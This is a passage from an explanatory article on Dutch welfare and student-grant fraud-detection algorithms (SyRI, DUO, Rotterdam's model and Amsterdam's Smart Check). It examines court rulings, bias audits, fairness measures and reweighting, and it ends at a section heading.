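A group of civil liberties organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a recognised aim such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion.

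In February 2020 the court accepted the state's aim of detecting fraud. Both sides agreed that social security depends on keeping out people who do not qualify. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They argued that SyRI projects had achieved little, but the court said the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* praised the ruling but found it somewhat disappointing that the court had accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need.

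The court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance. The state had kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but gave the court no way to verify this. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves, because the law did not require the state to tell them about it. The court considered that being named in a report significantly affected a person's private life, whether or not a penalty followed. It also objected that each agency judged for itself which of its files a project needed, and that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether the combined intrusion was justified. The court ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect.

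The court saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example on the basis of low socio-economic status or an immigration background, but it did not find that the system discriminated. Because of the secrecy around the system, the court could not assess whether the safeguards removed that risk, and this counted against the legislation. But it said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

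The court did not decide whether SyRI broke specific provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It did not order the state to publish the model, and it said that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. It also left in force the general provision that allows agencies to share data. The ruling therefore left room for a new law with better safeguards, even one that targeted the same neighbourhoods.

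### A short rule for student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, was far more open about its scoring rule. It pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while registered at an address where they do not live. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a rule to help decide whom to check, and its criteria were public throughout. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

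risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The adjustment, which was often zero, depended on a student's age in different official records and on how long the student had lived away. The table shows the scores of students aged 19 or 20 with no adjustment. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

| Distance from parents | Lower vocational (factor 1.2) | Upper vocational (1.1) | Higher professional (1.0) | University (0.8) |
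|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

Two 19-year-olds who both live 8 km from their parents can therefore end up in different risk categories because one attends a vocational college and the other a university.

The formula did not include ethnicity, but vocational students and students who lived near their parents were more likely than others to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Age on its own had the opposite effect, since younger students got more points but older students were more likely to have such a background.

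DUO staff then went through each region's students in order of score and chose by hand whom to investigate. Their instructions excluded student houses from home visits. Reasons for a visit included living with relatives, living near parents and sharing a small home with many people. According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), excluding student houses put students with a migration background at a disadvantage because fewer of them lived in such houses.

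### What the audits of student grants measured

In 2023 lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in disputes over the grant had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample. DUO commissioned outside research, and Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, published the first part as *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The foundation did not yet have data on students' backgrounds, so it examined whether the criteria predicted misuse.

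DUO's random checks found misuse by 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017. Its targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Targeted checks were therefore about ten times as likely to find misuse, although more than 60% of them found none. Both the formula and staff decisions influenced who was targeted, so these figures do not show how well the formula worked alone.

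In the random checks, distance was the only factor consistently related to misuse, and only for some distance bands. Education was related to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, and age showed no clear relationship. The two samples together contained only about 25 cases of misuse, so they could have missed a real effect. But they did not justify a rule that multiplied a student's score by 1.2 for attending a vocational college.

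Staff also gave distance extra weight. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but received home visits at 8.3 times the average rate. Algorithm Audit thought the instructions probably caused this by repeating a criterion already in the formula.

In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied grouped data on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin, using 2014 as the main year. The formula rated the first group as high risk 2.0 times as often, and staff chose them for home visits 6.2 times as often. Students in this group were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

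The formula produced a substantial disparity, and manual selection made it much larger. Even among students whom the formula rated as high risk, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. The auditors found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but they did not investigate how manual selection produced this disparity.

The apparent direction of the bias depends on the choice of measure. If the figures for all visits and for unfounded visits are both shares of the whole group, a visit to a student with a non-European background was about half as likely to be unfounded as a visit to a student of Dutch origin (3.0 divided by 6.2). Precision was therefore higher for the students whom DUO visited more often, even though their false positive share was three times as high. An auditor who looked only at precision might have concluded that DUO was too suspicious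 of students of Dutch origin.

Higher precision does not prove that misuse was more common among all students with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit could not determine whether it was, because the random samples were too small and the other data reflected DUO's own selection. It also could not test whether the home visits themselves were biased.

Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. They used a clustering method, which sorts students with similar characteristics into groups, to look for groups that the formula often rated as high risk. In the 2014 data, it produced three groups with high-risk rates of 50%, 19% and 3%, in which an estimated 41%, 17% and 10% of students had a non-European background. Large differences in risk ratings were expected because the method sorted students by the same three characteristics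 that the formula scored. An auditor can use the method to decide where to look, but needs outside data to establish which protected group is affected.

### Why nobody noticed, and how the government responded

Although the criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and in court judgments since 2012, Algorithm Audit found no sign that MPs, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias before 2023. In 2019, after the scale of the childcare scandal became clear, DUO checked whether its rule discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. It apparently never considered indirect discrimination. The transparency that the SyRI court demanded was not enough on its own, because measuring the rule's effect required statistics on students' backgrounds that DUO did not have. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticised the lack of proactive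 oversight and of any judicial investigation into discrimination.

After journalists raised the alarm, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the algorithm and told DUO to use only random checks (Erasmus Magazine, *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*). In March 2024 the accountancy firm PwC confirmed that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and the government apologised. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* adds that students had won one in four of their court cases against DUO. After the second audit, Dijkgraaf acknowledged that the bias appeared stronger than expected (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). The government announced €61 million in compensation.

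*DUO CUB*, an online timeline of the audits, lists an October 2024 ruling by a Dutch court that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory check is invalid. The data protection authority also found that DUO had broken the GDPR by making distinctions without objective justification. DataGuidance reported that DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

European law allows a neutral rule to disadvantage a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The education factor is hard to justify under this test because the evidence that it predicted misuse was so weak. Removing it would correct a misspecified rule. The distance factor is harder to judge. It helped predict misuse, but keeping it would continue to direct more visits to students with a non-European background, who more often lived near their parents. People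 who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the extra misuse DUO finds is worth that disparity.

### An inquiry, a judgment and an audit

The investigators in the three cases had different powers, which affected what they could find out. The data protection authority could demand documents, question staff and inspect the tax authority's systems, so it could establish when officials had used nationality and show that their earlier denials were wrong. It found discrimination because officials had used nationality without justification, regardless of how many more foreign parents they had investigated. This approach would not have worked for student grants, because the formula contained no prohibited characteristic.

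The SyRI court could make a binding ruling without seeing the model because it counted the state's secrecy against the state. But that secrecy also prevented the court from determining whether SyRI had treated any group unfairly. The student grant audits could measure a disparity and trace it to particular steps, but only because DUO and the statistics office provided the data. Algorithm Audit expressly left it to lawyers to decide whether the process was discriminatory.

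Dutch authorities still disagree about what should replace such systems. In May 2026 a state commission, set up after the childcare scandal, recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission thought officials were too likely to make prohibited distinctions when they filtered people by postcode, education or income.

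Random checks give every student the same chance of a visit, but they lead to many more visits to honest students. At the 2014 rates, DUO would need about 260 targeted visits to find 100 cases of misuse, with about 160 of them unfounded. Random checks would require nearly 2,800 visits, almost 2,700 of them unfounded. Someone who wants as few honest students as possible to be investigated would prefer targeting, while someone who wants the burden to fall equally on all groups would prefer random checks. Amsterdam hoped to avoid this choice by building a model that was both selective and fair, whereas Rotterdam had trained one on the results of its own past investigations.

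## Rotterdam: a model learned from past investigations

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Rotterdam's developers used an algorithm to derive the scoring rule from the results of 12,707 earlier investigations, whereas DUO's officials had written their own short rule. Rotterdam's rule was far too complicated for a claimant or caseworker to follow.

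### What went into the score

The model used 315 features from the city's welfare files. Some were ordinary facts such as age, sex, district and number of children. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists stranger ones, including the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sport. About 20 concerned language, including whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients. Another 54 were based on caseworkers' impressions, such as how well a person coped with setbacks.

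The city lost much of the meaning of those impressions when it turned them into data. In the comment fields, any comment became a 1 and a blank became a 0. A caseworker who wrote that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore affected the score exactly as much as one who wrote the opposite, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), first published in WIRED. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would affect a risk score. The feature for a person's language was 0 for half the people in the data, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

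In August 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, sent the council a list of the features and how much the model relied on each. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the list. The scale sets the most important feature at 100 and does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

| Feature | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
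|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.3 | Yes |
| Language requirement met | 4.2 | Yes |

The city removed sex from the list of features but kept a mother's age at her first birth, so a model trained on the rest could still have identified many claimants as women.

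Each year officials ranked everyone by score and re-examined about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. They chose others at random or by theme, and the model accounted for up to a third of all re-examinations. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy assessment of a planned successor, explains that the official conducting a re-examination does not know how the claimant was selected. This helps stop a high score from influencing the finding. Findings could lead to penalties. The city imposed 2,400 in 2019, some of which ended a person's benefits altogether.

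### The reviews before the suspension

Rotterdam's internal auditors published advice on the model in February 2021, and the municipal audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in April on the city's use of algorithms. *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") summarises the second review. The audit office could not trace how the developers had settled ethical questions, and claimants could not see what part the model had played in their selection. The office warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

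The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations, but argued that risk scoring reduced the burden on claimants. The trade union federation FNV, which had joined the case against SyRI, wrote to the council with a civil rights organisation. They argued that reducing the burden on everyone else could not make up for prejudiced treatment of one group (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). They wanted the city to stop scoring people until it knew whether this was lawful, and to help those who struggled with the paperwork. They also reminded councillors that Rotterdam's mayor had stopped a SyRI project in the city over doubts about its legality.

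Rotterdam suspended the model later that year and began choosing people at random.

### How reporters tested the model

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their reconstruction in March 2023. Lighthouse had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city also provided its own evaluations of the model and, when it faced possible court action, the trained model itself. It refused on privacy grounds to release the training data, but it sent charts of each feature in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the individual records behind the charts. The records included no names and did not show whether investigators had found a breach.

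Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes two kinds of test. In both, the reporters counted the top tenth of scores in the training data as high risk. The first compared real groups, such as the men and women in the data. For the second, the reporters made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores came from that attribute alone.

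| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Flagged just over twice as often as non-parents | With one child, flagged at 1.09 times the overall rate |
| Not having met the language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |

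The two tests can give quite different impressions. Being a woman raised the score, but other differences between the men and women in the data hid part of the effect. The reporters estimated that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Parenthood itself made little difference, and most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. Deleting the features for children would therefore have left most of that gap.

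Language had a larger effect. When the reporters changed all the features for Dutch proficiency together, people with weak Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with strong Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. But language is an imperfect measure of ethnicity. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented among high scorers, and the city would not tell the reporters how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background. The tests therefore do not show how much more often the city investigated any particular ethnic group.

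### How a profile reached the top of the list

To show how features combined, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his details until he became "Sara", an invented single mother. People ranked above 27,000 out of 30,000 were likely to be investigated.

| Change to the profile | Places moved up | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
| Make him a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
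| Add two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Make her single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Give her trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

None of these changes would have been enough alone, and nothing in the profile suggests that Sara broke a rule. The effect of each change depends on the others, because an answer in a decision tree determines which questions come next. The model might use a woman's relationship history and a man's language skills, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. Thousands of people have similar scores near the middle of the list, so a small increase there can move someone past many of them. The ranks are approximate because the reporters had to estimate them from the average and spread of the city's scores.

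A second invented profile, an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood, reached 28,746. When the reporters combined the two profiles, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old welfare recipient, entered her own details into the reconstruction for Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), also part of the WIRED series. The average profile scored 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.4174, and 20 years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre raised it above 0.4 again, and changing the sex from male to female raised it to 0.5123, apparently a much bigger jump than the average difference of almost 0.02. After she added her grown-up son and her divorce, the score was 0.643, which counted as high risk. The model had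 selected Ceelie for investigation in 2021. She had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother, and the city took more than five months to close the case, finding no wrongdoing.

### How accurate the model was

The city's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, examined a graph of the model's hit rate against its false positive rate and called its performance "essentially random guessing". The city maintained that the model worked, saying that from 2018 to 2021 the re-examinations it prompted led to stopped benefits and repayment demands more often than random or themed re-examinations did.

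Mitchell's description is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases. If the model raised that rate by half, 1,000 checks would find about 315 breaches instead of 210. Officials would need 1,500 random checks to find as many, troubling about 1,185 people whose claims were in order, compared with 685 using the model. The city therefore had grounds to say that scoring spared claimants, though more than two-thirds of the checks would still have found no breach.

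FNV's objection is about who those 685 people were. If they were mostly young mothers or people with weak Dutch, the city had reduced needless checks overall by directing more of them at those groups. The city refused to release the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not determine how unequal the burden was or whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

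### Where the labels came from

In the earlier example of two districts, keeping only investigated cases removed the distortion because officials had chosen at random whom to check. In Rotterdam, officials had chosen only some of the 12,707 cases at random. Others came from anonymous tips and from themed checks on a different group each year, such as all men in one postcode. Once the model was in use, the city retrained it every year on data that included the results of its own referrals. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, declined to give details of how the city had selected the people in the data.

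About half of the training cases were labeled "yes fraud", compared with the 21% that random checks found. Targeted checks would produce a gap like this if they were fairly good at finding breaches, but they could also distort what the model learned.

Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women on welfare are in breach. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 210 breaches. It also checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours and finds 500, because many of the tips are right. Every label is correct, but a model trained on these files will treat being a woman as a strong sign of fraud, because the files do not record that tips prompted the checks on women. The city then investigates more women, and their results go into the next year's training data. Random checks on women would weaken the false pattern, but only the city knows how many such checks its data contained.

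The training data also included very few young people. Matching their share of welfare recipients would have required about 880 cases involving someone under 27, but there were only 52. Age was still by far the most important feature, and younger people received higher scores. If most of those 52 cases had come from a themed check on young men, for example, the model's scores for young claimants would mainly reflect that check.

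Some of the patterns the model learned may have been real. Rotterdam acknowledged that many breaches occurred because recipients had to report small changes at once, through a process that many did not understand. People with weak Dutch may well make more mistakes in this process. The label counted these mistakes as fraud, so even if weak Dutch did predict breaches, officials would have been wrong to take a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

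The city said it aimed to find changes quickly, so that people did not receive too much or too little for long. In a letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) insisted that a re-examination was a periodic conversation and not a fraud investigation. If so, calling in people who struggle with forms could help them, but it was a threat to anyone who might lose their benefit over a mistake. The label was a poor record of fraud, but even a perfect record of breaches would not have settled whether the city should use it to help people or to penalise them.

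The labels also depended on rules that later changed. The city relaxed its limits on gifts from friends and family and allowed adults to live together without losing benefit. In 2023, a year that began with random selection, 89% of re-examinations found the payment lawful, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024). The earlier random checks had found about 79% lawful. The new rules may explain part of the increase, and a model trained on the old labels would have kept predicting breaches of the old rules.

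### What the audit could not test

The reporters tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021, though 70% of its features matched those of the 2017–18 model. They had no data on the city's current recipients, so they set their high-risk threshold using training cases, which tended to have higher scores. Changing one attribute at a time could produce unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results. One exception was the simple comparison by sex, in which men were now slightly more likely to be flagged. Being a woman still raised the score when everything else stayed the same.

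Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen the bias without such an experiment, by reading the list of features alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. They point out that almost none of the features had a direct causal link to fraud, and that many concerned motherhood, relationships and migration, which officials had long viewed with suspicion. A city can do this kind of review before it launches a model, when there are no results to test. But the list shows only which features the model used. The reporters needed experiments to establish that being a woman raised the score, and by how much.

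### A fairness rule that came too late

The model's code included a test for whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were flagged at higher rates than others. De Rotte told the reporters that the city had never run it. The city had run similar tests, however, which showed that some groups were over-represented among the highest scores. The city changed the selection of features four times but kept using the model until 2021. That year Moti still maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

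The Rotterdam algorithm's only objective was to predict what past investigations had found. By that standard, any feature that made the predictions more accurate improved the model, regardless of how it affected the people it described. The city had no written limit on over-representation, so a bad result did not oblige anyone to stop. Amsterdam later set out to test its model for bias before relying on it.

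De Rotte accepted the reporters' findings as valid and said the city had reached similar conclusions through its own tests. The city also conceded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also had trouble reading and writing. It said that no model could be completely free of bias.

Rotterdam's plans for a successor model included a written fairness rule. The developers would train the new model only on random checks and remove any feature with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. This would exclude the most obvious proxies, but several weaker ones together could still reveal a person's background. The developers would then compare the people selected with all welfare recipients. If women made up 40% of recipients, they should make up 40% of those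 selected.

This is statistical parity, which can make a model less accurate when base rates differ. The plan only required the model to be 1% more effective than random selection, so the city was prepared to give up a good deal of accuracy. The city also assumed that a model trained on random checks would beat random selection by definition. Random checks make the labels more representative, but they do not guarantee that the features predict anything.

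The city had hoped to introduce the new model in 2023. In a letter to the council that September, it described the algorithm as one it had used in the past.

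## Amsterdam: a system built to be fair, and why the city dropped it

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, while Rotterdam was still using its model. Smart Check was meant to screen new applications rather than score people already on benefits, as Rotterdam's model did. Until then, a caseworker had read every application and passed suspicious ones to the city's investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of the cases they received. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". The city hoped a model could eventually take over the first screening and make better choices about which applications to investigate.

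Officials put three aims in writing, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those they investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to outperform the caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More* (2025) adds that the purpose was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much has to repay it. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

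### How Smart Check scored an application

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how many points each value of a feature adds to or subtracts from an applicant's total. The model learns these points gradually during training, using many small decision trees. To score an applicant, it converts their total into a risk score between 0 and 1. These scores are much easier to explain than those from Rotterdam's model.

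Suppose an applicant starts at −0.4 points, gains 0.5 for having several addresses on file and gains 0.3 for an earlier application. Her total of 0.4 converts to a score of about 0.60, which is above Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56, so the model flags her. If it also subtracts 0.3 because of her assets, her total falls to 0.1 and her score to about 0.52, and it does not flag her. The points in this example are invented, but a caseworker could break down a real score in the same way to see which facts had affected it.

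The 15 features covered matters such as earlier benefits, assets, income and housing. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

An explainable model can still learn from unreliable labels. The label "investigation-worthy" meant that an application had warranted further checks, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to do the same, and its points would have shown how it did so without correcting the bias.

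Smart Check could not reject anyone by itself. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the procedure. An enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a colleague would investigate it if so, and someone in the income department would make the final decision. Caseworkers could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

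### Which wrong flags to equalise

To test for bias, the city had to define it. It chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of each group that is wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly.

They considered the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, but decided that it was too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups. However, it would have shown whether a flag was weaker evidence against people in one group than in another.

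The choice of measure determined which group seemed disadvantaged. The results below are for the city's original model. Lighthouse Reports published all but the last two rows, which follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
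| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied hit rate | 44% | 59% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure. But a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were wrong, so the false discovery rate showed the opposite bias.

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were not at fault. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, which leaves a base rate of 47%. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Putting these figures into the identity from the first section shows where the gap in false positive rates comes from:

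Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 ≈ 26%

Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 44%

The first number in each line depends on the base rate, the second depends on precision, and the third is the hit rate. The difference in base rates multiplies the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants by about 1.7. Their higher hit rate multiplies it by another 1.3, and their higher precision reduces it by about a quarter. Even if the model had been equally precise and equally good at finding faults in both groups, a faultless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a faultless Dutch one.

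Meeting the city's own standard would not have closed this gap either. Suppose the city had cut the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants were faultless, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The same share of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but faultless applicants would have been more likely to be flagged if they were non-Dutch.

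Lighthouse Reports attributes these figures to the original model, but it analysed that model on three sets of data, and it is unclear which applicants the figures describe. The high base rates resemble those in the training data, where more than half the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". But the false positive share is 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, which matches the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for the city's next test, on recent applications.

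The base rates are far too high to represent welfare claimants in general, since caseworkers flagged only about 7%. The difference between the rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants may partly reflect whom officials had chosen to investigate, so it does not show that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes.

### How the city corrected the model

The city's analysts obtained their first results in May 2022, the same month that the City of Amsterdam published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide to avoiding bias. They had run the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

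The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model is trained. They gave more weight to Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants without that label, and less weight to everyone else. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a common formula for the weights. Before reweighting, 47% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases have the label, compared with 52% overall.

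| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 280 | 1.11 | 312 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 320 | 0.90 | 288 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.87 | 208 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 1.20 | 192 |

After weighting, 52% of the cases in each group have the label, so a feature no longer predicts the label merely because it is common among non-Western applicants.

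Reweighting does not correct individual labels, though. If officials had been wrong about 40 of the 240 non-Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy, the formula would reduce the weight of the 200 correct labels as much as that of the 40 wrong ones. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) similarly criticises technical corrections in general because they often equalise results regardless of what caused the difference. If the labels are doubtful, nobody can tell which ones are wrong, and the correction may help the right people only by luck.

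The city could have known that such methods were fallible. Joosje Goedhart had studied them at the City of Amsterdam for a master's thesis completed in 2020 and concluded that they did not always work as promised (described in de Ree, *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*). Goedhart recommended monitoring the results of any algorithm in use.

At first reweighting seemed to have worked. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who joined at this stage and managed the pilot, took the results as a sign that the project could continue. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

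The model had become less fair by other measures. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The team had corrected only for nationality, so the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. It had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

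### The live pilot

The city then piloted Smart Check on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August 2023, while the register entry gives April–July.

The number of investigations went up, although the project was mainly meant to reduce it. Investigations were about as likely to find a problem as they had been when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those the city had found in the original model.

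Accounts differ on whether caseworkers kept screening applications while the model was running. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the conclusion that Smart Check was no better than a caseworker rests on a comparison with earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

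### Why the pilot went wrong

The excess of investigations is the easiest result to explain. More than half the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model predicted far more problems than an ordinary set of applications contains. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising it.

A higher threshold might also have made the model look more effective. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, but a similar share of its flags were correct. If the riskiest applications got the highest scores, flagging only those would have made a larger share of the flags correct, perhaps larger than the caseworkers' share. The poor result therefore does not prove that the model was useless for choosing whom to check.

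The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. Correcting for one characteristic can have side effects on others, as it did for parents. But the reweighted model was still biased against men when the city tested it before the pilot. The same model was biased against women once it was live, so reweighting alone cannot have caused the change.

One possibility is that people who applied in the summer of 2023 were in different circumstances from those in the earlier test, which used applications from 2021 and early 2022. The correction was based on the relationship between nationality and the labels in past investigations. If that relationship was weaker among new applicants, the same correction would have gone too far and put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage.

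The earlier test may also have been too optimistic. Experts had re-investigated the applications that the first model flagged, but the reweighted model would have flagged some different ones. Unless the experts checked those too, the city had no reliable outcomes for them, another instance of the selective labels problem. The team also developed the correction after seeing the first results, so it needed fresh applications to test whether the improvement would last. The pilot provided them, but mistakes made during the pilot affected real people.

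Chance could account for some of the change, since the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, the difference would be 22%, but a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If it wrongly flagged 176 women and 144 men, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 20. The percentage alone therefore does not show whether chance is a likely explanation. Weerts also warns that results for small groups are unreliable, and reports that data specialists in Dutch public bodies want guidance on how to test them.

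Finally, the people judging the flags may have applied different standards in the early test and the pilot. A false positive was a flagged application that an official considered not worth investigating, and officials could disagree about that. The experts who reviewed the early test knew their findings would have no consequences, whereas staff in the pilot were handling live cases. If the pilot staff accepted flags more or less readily than the experts had, the measured bias would have changed even if the model had selected the same people.

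The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. The reversed biases could be due to a change in applicants, a weak earlier test, chance or inconsistent judgements, and the available figures are not enough to tell which. More time and larger samples would have helped to separate these explanations, but the city would have had to keep using the model on applicants in the meantime.

### The caseworkers were biased too

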